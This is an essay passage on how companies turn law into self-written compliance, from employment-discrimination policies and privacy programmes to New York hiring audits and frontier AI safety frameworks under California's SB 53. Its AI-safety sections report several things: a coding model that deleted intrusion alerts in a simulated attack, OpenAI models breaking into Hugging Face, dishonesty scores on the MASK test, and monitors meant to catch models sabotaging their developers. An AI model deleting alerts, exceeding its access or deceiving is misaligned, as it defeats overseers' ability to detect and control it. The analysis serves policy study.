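Personnel managers and lawyers had to work out what a law like that required of their companies. They tended to see the danger as lawsuits rather than discrimination. So they created things a court could see, such as written policies, training courses, diversity offices and complaint procedures, and other companies copied them. Some of these measures did real good, but a company can also appoint a diversity officer with no power, or set up a review board that rejects every complaint.

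People then began to apply the law within these structures. An employee who thought her manager had denied her a promotion because of her sex would go to the diversity officer, and the company's own staff would decide whether this was discrimination. If an employee sued, the company could point to its procedure as a sign of good faith, or complain that she had not used it.

Judges came last, at first merely mentioning the policies and procedures in their opinions. Later they treated them as relevant evidence, and eventually some took their existence as enough to show that the company had not discriminated. Edelman called this process "legal endogeneity" because the law's meaning ends up coming from the organisations it is supposed to control.

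The Supreme Court encouraged this. In *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* (1998), it gave employers a defence against some harassment claims if they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the employee had unreasonably failed to use the procedures available. The rule is sensible if judges check whether the procedures work. In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), the company's policy gave employees no protection against retaliation and told them to report harassment to their immediate supervisor, who in this case was the alleged harasser. The court acknowledged these defects but said that "any reasonable policy will do" and ruled for the employer.

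### What 1,024 court opinions show

In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Law students, each with at least 100 hours of training, recorded how judges treated 45 kinds of company structure. They counted a judge as deferring to a structure if the judge used it as evidence of fairness with no examination or only a nominal one, or relied on it despite admitting it was inadequate. They did not count a judge as deferring after any real examination, even a minimal one, so the figures probably understate deference.

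Deference appeared in 20 to 30 per cent of district court opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35 per cent by 1999. In appeal court opinions, it rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30 per cent by the mid-1990s.

Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, used the same judicial opinions to study who won. The last column of the table shows their regression results converted into odds, adjusted for the judge's politics, the type of claim and other differences between cases.

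| What the judge did with a company structure | Average number per case | Effect of each one on the employee's odds of winning at least something |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted it without real scrutiny | 0.40 | Down by about two-thirds |
| Examined it and found it adequate | 0.22 | Down by about 70 per cent |
| Examined it and found it inadequate | 0.20 | Up roughly 70-fold, though the estimate is imprecise |

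Employees won something in 43 per cent of the cases. Starting from that average, their chance would fall to about 20 per cent if a judge accepted one of the employer's structures without examining it. Structures accepted this way helped employers almost as much as those that judges examined and found adequate, and there were almost twice as many of them.

A judge may decide for the employer on other grounds and then mention the policy to make the opinion look better. Krieger and colleagues admit that they cannot rule this out from written opinions, but they doubt that it fully explains the link between deference and employer victories, for two reasons. The link was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. It also held in rulings on whether to end a case before trial, where judges must not draw inferences against the employee.

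They add that the direction of causation hardly matters, because employers learn either way that an ineffective policy will protect them. That seems right about employers' incentives, but the direction matters more to someone designing an AI law. Telling judges to examine a safety framework carefully would do little good if they cite frameworks only after making up their minds.

Some compliance structures worked. Krieger and colleagues cite research finding that hiring or promotion plans with specific goals and timetables, for which companies were accountable, increased the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training and networking programmes did little. The effective plans had results that outsiders could count. Catastrophic AI risk has no such measure, because even a careless company will usually go a year without causing a catastrophe.

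### Inside the privacy office

In *Privacy Law's False Promise*, Waldman (2020) argues that privacy law is going the same way. He attended industry conferences and webinars, surveyed and interviewed technology companies and the firms that sell them compliance products, and read the journals and blogs that privacy professionals write for each other. He also drew on a twenty-month project of interviews with privacy officers, lawyers and engineers. He found some of the engineers through earlier interviewees and recruited others at conferences and through mailing lists to broaden the sample. His later book, *Industry Unbound*, extends the work to nearly four years of interviews, surveys and observation.

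He found plenty of vague law for companies to interpret. The GDPR requires privacy "by design and by default", but the official guidance he quotes states only that companies that put privacy first would be well placed to respect the principle. The FTC punished companies for failing to disclose their practices "adequately" but never defined the word. It also brought only about ten privacy cases a year, so companies had long periods to settle on their own interpretations.

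Other rules were clear but mainly required documents. Under the GDPR, a company planning a high-risk use of data must first assess the risk to the people concerned. Waldman describes an article in a professional journal that acknowledges the assessments are meant to protect people but is mostly about how they can reduce the company's exposure to fines. SB 53's catastrophic-risk assessments could easily become a way to protect the company too, since lawyers will read every draft with a future lawsuit in mind.

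According to Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019), Waldman thinks privacy policies, impact assessments, training, audits and paper trails have replaced real protection. He told Axios that they were "really just window dressing".

He doesn't accuse privacy officers of bad faith, and many of those he met were working hard to protect customers. Privacy officers thought about keeping customers' trust, while many of the engineers building the products thought about which options to offer on a screen. The engineers made privacy decisions case by case and often put speed and efficiency first. A company with a thorough privacy policy and a committed privacy officer could therefore still release a product that reflected neither.

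Interviews like these are good evidence of how people in the industry think about the law, but weaker evidence of how common each attitude is or how much data a company would have collected if its compliance staff had thought differently. Solove finds much of Waldman's criticism persuasive but still believes that privacy programmes are generally good.

### Privacy officers who changed what companies did

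Bamberger and Mulligan had drawn a much more positive picture in *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), based on interviews with American chief privacy officers whom their peers had named as leaders in the field. These officers treated legal rules as a minimum and had begun to ask whether a new product would violate customers' expectations, as well as whether the notice was in order. Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the change to the FTC's growing role, pressure from advocates, the press and the market, and the rise of privacy as a profession.

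Bamberger and Mulligan later extended their research to Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom, with more than 100 interviews in all. *Privacy on the Ground* (2015) reports that corporate privacy practice was strongest in Germany and the United States, where regulation was more ambiguous. Companies in France and Spain, where the rules were stricter, tended towards box-ticking. A simple reading of Edelman's theory would predict more box-ticking under the vaguer laws.

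In an interview with Solove, Bamberger and Mulligan described what the strong programmes had in common. Privacy reached the board's agenda. A senior officer dealt with regulators and campaigners outside the company and had enough status inside it to influence strategy. The company also placed people with privacy expertise in the teams that designed its products. Bamberger and Mulligan call this last arrangement the "managerialization" of privacy, though Edelman and Waldman use the same word for the process by which a law loses its substance.

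Bamberger and Mulligan's main example is Yahoo, which in 2004 gave the Chinese government information that identified a dissident journalist, Shi Tao, who went to prison. After a congressional hearing, lawsuits and widespread condemnation, Yahoo gave its privacy staff more power and money and started a human rights programme. Several years later it fought the US National Security Agency's demands for customer data in a secret court. Bamberger and Mulligan say the law had not changed in the meantime. But the two cases involved different governments and legal systems, so it is hard to know how much the privacy staff contributed. The public humiliation alone might have been enough to change how Yahoo responded.

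### Why the two sets of interviews disagree

The disagreement comes partly from whom the researchers studied. Bamberger and Mulligan began with privacy officers whom other officers admired, so they were bound to find impressive programmes. Waldman included engineers and compliance vendors, who see what happens to a policy after the officer issues it. His complaint that privacy decisions never reached the engineers also fits Bamberger and Mulligan's account. They say a good programme needs, among other things, privacy expertise inside the design teams, and most of the companies Waldman studied may have lacked it.

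The two accounts also differ on vague law, whose effect depends on who has the last word on what it means. A vague rule worries a company if a regulator or a hostile newspaper may later decide that the company broke it, and a privacy officer can use that worry to win arguments with the product team. The company has little to worry about if the regulator will accept a well-kept file. The statute was equally vague across the employment cases, but judges who looked hard at a structure and found it inadequate nearly always helped the employee, while judges who took it on trust helped the employer.

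To test this directly, researchers could rank companies by their privacy officers' authority, then measure what each company does with data. They could count the products an officer had delayed or altered, or use software to record how much tracking each company's sites do. If companies with powerful officers tracked people just as much as the rest, Waldman's view would be better supported. The interviews cannot settle the dispute because they mostly record what insiders said about their own work.

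The same question arises about safety staff at frontier AI companies, because SB 53 leaves each company to decide whether anyone in charge of safety can stop a release.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, was an early attempt to regulate an AI product through published audits. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it each year for race and sex bias, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

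The central figure in each audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate for one group ÷ selection rate for the most-selected group

If a tool passes 60 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool.

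Much else depends on the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules do not settle how auditors should get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An employer may also leave out certain historical data as long as it discloses the omission. A market in compliance products has followed. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their auditing company built to streamline audits, and warn that problems with data reliability and coverage still need attention.

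Most employers never got as far as these difficulties. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports, from fewer than 5 per cent of the employers, and 13 notices to applicants.

The study could not show that the other 373 were breaking the law. The law applies only to a tool that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if its score is the only factor in the decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides a conclusion reached in another way. A company that gives the score the same weight as an interview can reasonably decide that it needs no audit. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such software, may use it in a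 way the law doesn't cover, or may be ignoring the law, and an applicant can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

Employers' discretion also makes the published audits hard to interpret. Nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with low ratios also had a strong reason to conclude that the law did not apply to them, because a rejected applicant could use a low ratio in a discrimination suit.

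The city agency in charge, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, did little to fill the gap. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible breach, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), said the agency had particular trouble spotting breaches when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit.

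The audit also criticised the agency for handling complaints inconsistently and seldom looking for violations on its own initiative. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has promised to adopt most of the recommendations. Better complaint handling will have a limited effect, because applicants who don't know that software rejected them won't know to complain.

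The city could require every large employer to post either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool, with reasons. Posting neither would then be a violation, and so would posting a false statement, which a former recruiter could report.

The frontier AI laws start from a better position because they cover only a handful of famous companies, and it would be obvious if one published no framework. New York and Illinois will also require large developers to file a statement with the state. But companies will still decide in private whether some requirements apply to them. Outsiders can look up a company's revenue, but they usually cannot tell how much computing power it used to train a model, or whether a new version is different enough from the last to need its own transparency report.

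### What developers publish about their training data

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, covers far more developers than SB 53. Anyone who offers a generative AI system to the public in California must post a "high-level summary" of the data used to develop it, including where the data came from, roughly how many data points there are, whether the data contains personal information or copyrighted work, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and how the developer cleaned it.

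*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces how the bill became vaguer as it went through the legislature. An early version required "a description" of the data. After industry groups objected that the bill threatened trade secrets, legislators changed this to "a high-level summary", and later allowed companies to give a general range for the number of data points.

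OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all responded. OpenAI posted a short document saying that it uses publicly available data, synthetic (computer-generated) data, and data from partners, users, human trainers and researchers. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI, from advertising to YouTube. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every item on the statute's list. Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the three documents is specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data.

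The EU gives developers less room to choose what they disclose. In July 2025, the European Commission published a template that every provider of a general-purpose model must fill in and post on its website. Providers must describe each type of source separately and list the domains that supplied the most web data. Readers can therefore compare two companies' summaries line by line, which they can't do with OpenAI's and Google's paragraphs. Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models on the market before August 2025.

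### xAI's lawsuit

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued in federal court in the last days of 2025 to block California's AB 2013. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI argued that the law violated the Fifth Amendment by taking its property without compensation and the First by forcing it to speak, and it also brought a claim under the Fourteenth.

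In early March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He criticised xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains that xAI could sue because California would not rule out enforcing the law against it, but that its trade-secret claim was too abstract. The company appealed. In July 2026 the Knight First Amendment Institute filed a brief in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), asking the federal appeals court for the western states to uphold the judge's decision on the free speech claim.

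OpenAI's summary makes xAI's argument look weak. A rival would learn nothing from being told that OpenAI uses public, licensed, user-supplied and synthetic data, so if AB 2013 requires only that, it destroys no secrets. If the law requires much more, xAI's objection is stronger, but OpenAI may not have complied. Which reading is right depends on how much detail a "high-level summary" must contain, and the statute gives little guidance on that. For now, the companies are deciding for themselves, as employers did with Title VII.

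### Three gaps in one summary

Shen and colleagues identify three gaps between what training-data laws are meant to achieve and what they do achieve. Several of the ten researchers come from the Stanford team that scores AI companies on transparency, so the criticism comes from people who want disclosure to work. OpenAI's training-data summary illustrates all three gaps.

The specification gap is the mismatch between a law's goal and the facts it makes companies disclose. AB 2013's supporters hoped it would help consumers choose products, protect privacy and copyright, and reduce bias. These goals require different information, and most require far more than a summary contains.

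| Who is asking, and why | What would answer the question | What AB 2013 requires |
|---|---|---|
| A novelist: did the company train on my book? | A way to search the training data for a particular text | Whether the data include any copyrighted work |
| A private citizen: am I in the data? | A way to search the data for a name | Whether the data include personal information |
| An auditor: do the data represent the population? | A large random sample, or all of the data | A general account of the sources |
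| A tester: had the model already seen the exam questions? | A way to search the data for those questions | A general account of how the company processed the data |

OpenAI states that it takes steps to "reduce the amount of personal information in our training datasets". From this, the citizen in the second row learns only that the datasets contain less personal information than they might have. Even with complete data, the auditor could not tell whether the model is biased, because a developer can correct for unrepresentative data during training or produce a biased model from representative data. SB 53 has a similar weakness, because the public wants to know whether a model is safe and the law requires the company to describe how it assesses safety.

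The enforcement gap concerns whether companies publish what the law requires and whether what they publish is true. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it. The Attorney General can probably sue under California's general unfair competition law, for up to $2,500 per violation, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53. A private person who sues must show that the missing disclosure itself caused a financial loss. A photographer, for example, would have to prove that she lost money because OpenAI's disclosure was vague, which is harder than proving that she lost money because it used her pictures. A company also risks much less money by staying vague than by listing the copyrighted works it used, since the list would be evidence for everyone who might sue it.

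Outsiders can do little to check OpenAI's statement. A model may never repeat a line of a book it learned from, and models sometimes reproduce word for word a passage that was not in their training data. Food labels are easier to check because a laboratory can measure the vitamins in a can of soup. Even so, Shen and colleagues report that American regulators found in 1994 that 48 per cent of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The regulators then gave up random sampling. There is no laboratory test for training data, so someone would have to inspect the data directly.

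Closing those two gaps would still leave the outcome gap, between an accurate disclosure and any change in what companies do. If OpenAI published a complete and true list of its sources, a customer who disliked it would struggle to find a capable competitor that had not also trained on most of the public internet. Users can at least act on one part of OpenAI's summary, the notice that they can opt out of having their own data used for training. The summary has nothing comparable for a writer whose work was already online. For that reason, Shen and colleagues would aim these disclosures at journalists, academics and non-profit groups, and they recommend that each law pursue one clear goal.

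Companies can also change the disclosure instead of the conduct. When the United States required food makers to declare sesame, an allergen, more products began to list it as an ingredient because declaring it was less risky than leaving it out. People with sesame allergies ended up with fewer foods to choose from. Google's training-data statement works in much the same way. Its warning that the datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright" is broad enough to cover almost any dataset the company might use.

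## Holding companies to promises they wrote themselves

Google had good reason to word its warning about copyrighted training data so broadly, because a company that promises less is less likely to break a promise. American regulators have taken action over broken privacy promises since 1998, and SB 53 lets California do the same with promises about AI safety.

### How the FTC made privacy policies enforceable

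The FTC can act against "deceptive" business practices, and it treated a privacy policy as a claim about a product, like a carmaker's claim about fuel consumption. Under a 1983 FTC policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and could affect their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. It also presumes that a company's express claims matter to customers, so it can enforce a policy that hardly anyone has read.

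The FTC brought the first online case in 1998, against GeoCities, which hosted personal web pages. GeoCities had told members that it would not share their information without permission, but the FTC alleged that it was passing the information to marketers.

A case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course, dealt with a company that changed its promises. Gateway had told customers it would not sell, rent or lend their personal information without their explicit consent. In 2003 it began renting out that information, including the sex and age range of customers' children. A couple of months later it rewrote its privacy policy to say it would provide information to "reputable companies" from time to time, and applied the new policy to people who had signed up under the old one.

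In 2004 the FTC alleged that the first rentals were deceptive and that applying the new policy to old data was unfair. Gateway settled, agreeing to give up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals and to get customers' express consent before applying any such policy change to data it already held. In the FTC's view, then, a company may promise less in future, but it must keep the promise it made to existing customers when it took their data.

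Gateway paid so little partly because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception. The agency usually negotiates a twenty-year order and can seek fines if the company breaks it.

Facebook went through both stages. In December 2009 it changed its site and made public information that some users had marked as private, such as their lists of friends. It also told users that they could restrict information to friends, although apps that those friends used could still collect it. The FTC made its order against Facebook final in August 2012. Facebook paid nothing under the order, but it had to stop misrepresenting its privacy controls, get express consent before overriding users' settings, and run a privacy programme that outside assessors would review every two years.

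The FTC began investigating again in 2018, after newspapers reported that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through an app. The agency alleged that Facebook had broken the 2012 order, partly by misleading users about how much of their data their friends' apps could still collect. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 per cent of its 2018 revenue and by far the largest privacy penalty until then. Its share price rose the day the press reported the figure. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement because they thought it too weak.

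### The reward for promising little

Gateway would probably have been safe if it had used its second policy from the start, because customers would have had no older, stricter promise to hold it to, and it is hard to prove that a company is not "reputable". Careful lawyers learn from cases like this to write that the company "may" share data with "partners". A precise promise also creates work, because someone has to make sure every engineer keeps it.

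When a company's policy is vague, the FTC can still challenge a misleading omission, or call a practice unfair whatever the policy says. But it has brought few privacy cases, and the easiest cases to win are those where a company plainly broke a promise.

SB 53 has the same structure, since a large developer must follow a framework that it wrote and may revise. Unlike the FTC, California can seek a fine for the first breach. But SB 53 restricts revisions less than the FTC's approach does. A Gateway customer could expect her address to stay protected by the policy in force when she gave it. No one can similarly expect a safety framework to stay in force. A developer can weaken its framework, release a model under the weaker version the next day, and wait up to 30 days after the change to publish it with a justification.

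Four episodes from the law's first year or just before it show what developers have done with this freedom. Most of the accusations come from the Midas Project, a watchdog group that wants stricter rules. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* is the group's fullest account. The companies' own documents confirm much of it and sometimes make their conduct look worse.

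### OpenAI and the "ambiguous" safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's best-known set of safety commitments, defines two danger levels, High and Critical, and requires safeguards for each. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had no definitive proof that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out.

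The system card describes at length the safeguards against customers using the model for hacking. The dispute was about separate safeguards meant to stop the model itself from deceiving or sabotaging OpenAI while the company's own staff use it. OpenAI had been monitoring internal use for five months, but the monitoring software reviewed the model's work only after it was done. OpenAI conceded that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal use.

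OpenAI explained the gap in a note, saying it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that any model rated High for cybersecurity needed these safeguards before internal use. It said it had meant that the safeguards were necessary only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

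The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework and therefore violated SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI was "confident" it had complied. OpenAI said the model had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests, which measure something related, and that its internal experts agreed. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the same documents and did not find the wording ambiguous.

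OpenAI's position depends on long-range autonomy, but the company admitted in its system card that it had no robust tests for this capability and no settled threshold. When OpenAI revised the framework in 2025, *Updating our Preparedness Framework* listed long-range autonomy as a research topic, outside the categories the company formally tracked. So if OpenAI's reading is right, it had made a safeguard depend on a condition that nobody could reliably check.

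The system card also contains contrary evidence. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in simulated attacks on computer networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one exercise the model found a key in a log file, used it to get into the security system, and deleted the alerts its intrusion had set off. US government testers reported that it was still finding new results after tens of hours of analysis. None of this proves that the model could have sabotaged OpenAI unnoticed. But OpenAI assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it, even though it assumed that the model had dangerous cyber skills because it could not rule them out.

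Under the FTC's 1983 statement, if reasonable customers could read a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. By that standard, OpenAI's note comes close to an admission. SB 53 has no such rule, so the Attorney General would have to persuade a court that the stricter reading was correct. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation.

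SB 53 may not even have covered the disputed promise. OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates as its framework under California's law. The Preparedness Framework remains the company's own approach, including where it goes further than the law requires. The second document is undated, so it may not have applied in February. If it did, California may not have been able to directly enforce the promise that OpenAI and its critics were arguing about that month, though a misleading statement about catastrophic risk would still have been illegal.

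OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Frontier Governance Framework set nearly identical thresholds for the most dangerous hacking skills. A model reaches the top level if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The Frontier Governance Framework has no such rule for that level. In it, OpenAI promises only not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above "acceptable" levels.

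The difference became important in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*, reported that the models had worked independently for days, which made it hard to argue that they lacked long-range autonomy. Several experts thought the models had also reached the Critical level. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, agreed on a plain reading but thought OpenAI could dispute it, because the flaws the models exploited might not count as "all severity levels". Nolan asked OpenAI whether the models met the standard. The company did not answer that question but promised a technical report after its review.

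In August OpenAI paused its largest planned run of one type of training while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared another version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The framework had promised roughly this for a Critical model. But the pause came after the break-in, when OpenAI was already under heavy public pressure (California has since sued the company), so it is weak evidence that the written promise made OpenAI pause.

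### xAI's 50 per cent rule

xAI made a much more precise promise. xAI (2025) published its *Risk Management Framework* on 20 August 2025, with a numerical condition for releasing a model: it had to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The test puts a model under pressure to lie, asks it separately what it believes, and compares the two answers.

This limit was lenient. xAI's leading model, Grok 4, already met it with a dishonesty rate of 43 per cent. Within about a week, the company released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that exceeded it. The table shows what happened to the rule afterwards.

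| Date | Framework or model | Condition for release | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | *Risk Management Framework* | Below 50% on MASK | |
| Late August 2025 | Grok Code Fast 1 | Below 50% | 71.9% |
| 17 November 2025 | Grok 4.1 | Below 50% | 49% or 46%, depending on the version |
| 30 December 2025 | First framework under SB 53 | Below 50% on MASK | |
| 7 April 2026 | Grok 4.20 | Below 50% | 27% on a modified test |
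| 30 June 2026 | Replacement framework | Risks "determined to be acceptable" | |
| July 2026 or later | Grok 4.5 | No pass mark | 0.67% on a regraded test |

The 71.9 per cent figure comes from xAI's own report on the model, quoted in the blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. xAI said it released the model because it had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4 and was unlikely to be widely used as a general assistant. For those reasons, xAI was not seriously concerned about the result. The rule had no exception for coding models, though these might have been good reasons to write a different rule. Gallagher also argues that loss of control is a bigger worry with a model that edits files and runs commands than with one that only chats.

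The breach had no consequence under SB 53 because the law was not yet in force. Drew pointed this out in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* the week Newsom signed the law, and suggested that xAI should heed it. Grok 4.1 then scored just under the limit, according to the figures in The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy*.

At the end of December xAI (2025) replaced the document with a *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* written to comply with SB 53, and kept the 50 per cent rule. From 1 January 2026, xAI therefore had a legally binding numerical limit, which most developers did not. Grok 4.20 met it comfortably, according to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

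The limit lasted six months. The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June no longer includes MASK or another rule from the earlier versions, which required models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI now promises to proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, and says it "may utilize public and internal benchmarks" to measure some of them. It says it expects to change the framework significantly as its models improve, but does not explain in the new text why it removed the numbers.

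xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* describes the model's dishonesty score as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". The score was far better than Grok 4.20's, but xAI had also changed the marking so that a model which was obviously playing a role no longer counted as lying. That is a reasonable correction, because an actor who says he is Napoleon isn't lying. It does mean that nobody can tell from the two scores how much more honest the model has become.

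Parts of xAI's new framework look borrowed. It shares several sentences almost word for word with OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, including a promise that "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". OpenAI's document sets out such tiers, but xAI's does not, so readers cannot see the tiers xAI says it reviews. The two companies may have drawn on a common template, and xAI may keep its tiers in a fuller version for the EU's AI Office. Still, Edelman described employers copying each other's anti-discrimination policies in much the same way.

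### Google's Deep Think update

The case against Google is less clear, and it rests mainly on Gallagher's account. On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to carry out new risk evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

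The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any safety evaluations for the Deep Think update. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google said additional safety evaluations had confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, and that the public had used it for seven days before Google published its risk evaluation.

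That may be right, but the score alone doesn't prove it. A company can raise a model's score by letting it reason for longer, without training a new model. If Google did carry out the extra evaluations, it may have kept its promise to evaluate without telling the public the results. An outsider would need to know which model was running and what Google had tested.

Even after a large jump on a public benchmark, Google can argue that the jump is not a "material increase in performance," because the company decides whether a reasoning test is relevant to weapons or cyberattacks. Google could have prevented this dispute by naming in advance the tests and the size of improvement that would trigger a new evaluation.

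### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic had made the strictest promise of the four. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, it promised to put certain protections in place or pause if a model reached certain dangerous capabilities. Anthropic supported SB 53, arguing that the law would stop developers from quietly abandoning practices like these.

In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework* for SB 53. The Responsible Scaling Policy would remain a voluntary statement of what Anthropic considered best practice, even where that differed from the law. Gallagher describes the compliance document as much thinner than the policy, with tiers of risk but no binding protections for each tier. In February 2026, Anthropic issued the third version of the Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the commitment to pause.

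Anthropic was open about the change. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *Time* magazine that the company could not make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason, writing that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think that Anthropic had given in to this pressure and made unreasonable judgements.

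A serious objection to strict promises is that they give the people running a company's tests a strong reason not to find a dangerous capability, if finding it would oblige the company to stop work while its rivals carried on. A company with a looser policy can more easily be honest about what its model can do. Readers of its safety reports might then get better information, though they would no longer have the strict promise.

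But Karnofsky's argument applies to a promise that one company makes alone. If every developer had to pause at the same point, Anthropic would lose less ground to its rivals by finding danger. The argument also does not explain why the legally binding document should be the less detailed one. Like OpenAI, Anthropic has kept its more detailed commitments in a policy that it can describe as voluntary. A company that expects the state to enforce whatever it writes has good reason to do this, and SB 53 permits it.

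In principle, the FTC's deception power has no such gap, because it covers any public claim that misleads customers, whatever the company calls the document. But the agency would still have to show that a promise about bioweapons could affect a customer's choice of chatbot.

### What a broken promise costs

A company thinking only about money will keep an inconvenient promise if

*p* × *F* > *G*

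where *p* is the chance of being caught and penalised, *F* is the fine, and *G* is what the company gains by breaking the promise.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to a securities filing described in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). That is about $128,000 a minute, so the company took in the equivalent of the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 in less than eight minutes.

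Suppose a developer of this size could release a model a week earlier by skipping a safeguard it had promised, and that the model would raise its revenue by 1 per cent. A week's revenue is about $1.3 billion, so the extra income would be $13 million. If half of that went on computing and other costs, the gain would be $6.5 million.

A company faces a penalty only if an outsider notices the broken promise, the Attorney General then sues, and the state wins. If the chances of these steps are 50, 20 and 50 per cent, the chance of a penalty is 5 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the conclusion that a penalty is unlikely hardly depends on their exact values.

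| Law | Maximum fine | Expected fine at a 5% chance | Does it exceed the $6.5 million gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | $50,000 | No |
| New York and Illinois, repeat violation | $3 million | $150,000 | No |
| EU, 3% of an annual turnover of $68 billion | $2.04 billion | $102 million | Yes |

Even if California caught and punished every violation, the company would still gain $5.5 million, so better enforcement can't fix the problem unless the fine also rises. With a 5 per cent chance of a penalty, the fine would have to be about $130 million to offset the gain. The EU figure assumes that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is typical of the whole year. The real maximum would be lower because the EU bases the fine on the previous year's turnover and the company is growing fast, but even a tenth of it would be enough in this example.

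The Attorney General could get a larger sum under California's law by counting many violations, for instance one for each missing safeguard or each day without it. No court has yet decided how to count them. Companies also have reasons other than fines to keep their promises. Business customers may leave a developer they don't trust, employees may resign or report it, and a broken promise could help an injured person win a negligence suit. For a company that cares about its reputation for safety, these risks probably matter more than a $1 million fine.

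A company would gain less than in this example from avoiding a week's delay if no rival were about to release anything. But it could gain much more when several companies are racing, which is when a rushed release is most dangerous.

A company can lower its chance of a penalty by wording its framework vaguely, which makes a breach harder to notice and prove. xAI's critics only had to compare 71.9 with 50, while Google's had to infer which model was running and OpenAI's had to argue about grammar. A developer caught breaking a precise promise therefore has a reason to make the next one vaguer. xAI's framework of June 2026 fits this pattern, though the company may have had other reasons for rewriting it.

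### Should the law set minimum contents?

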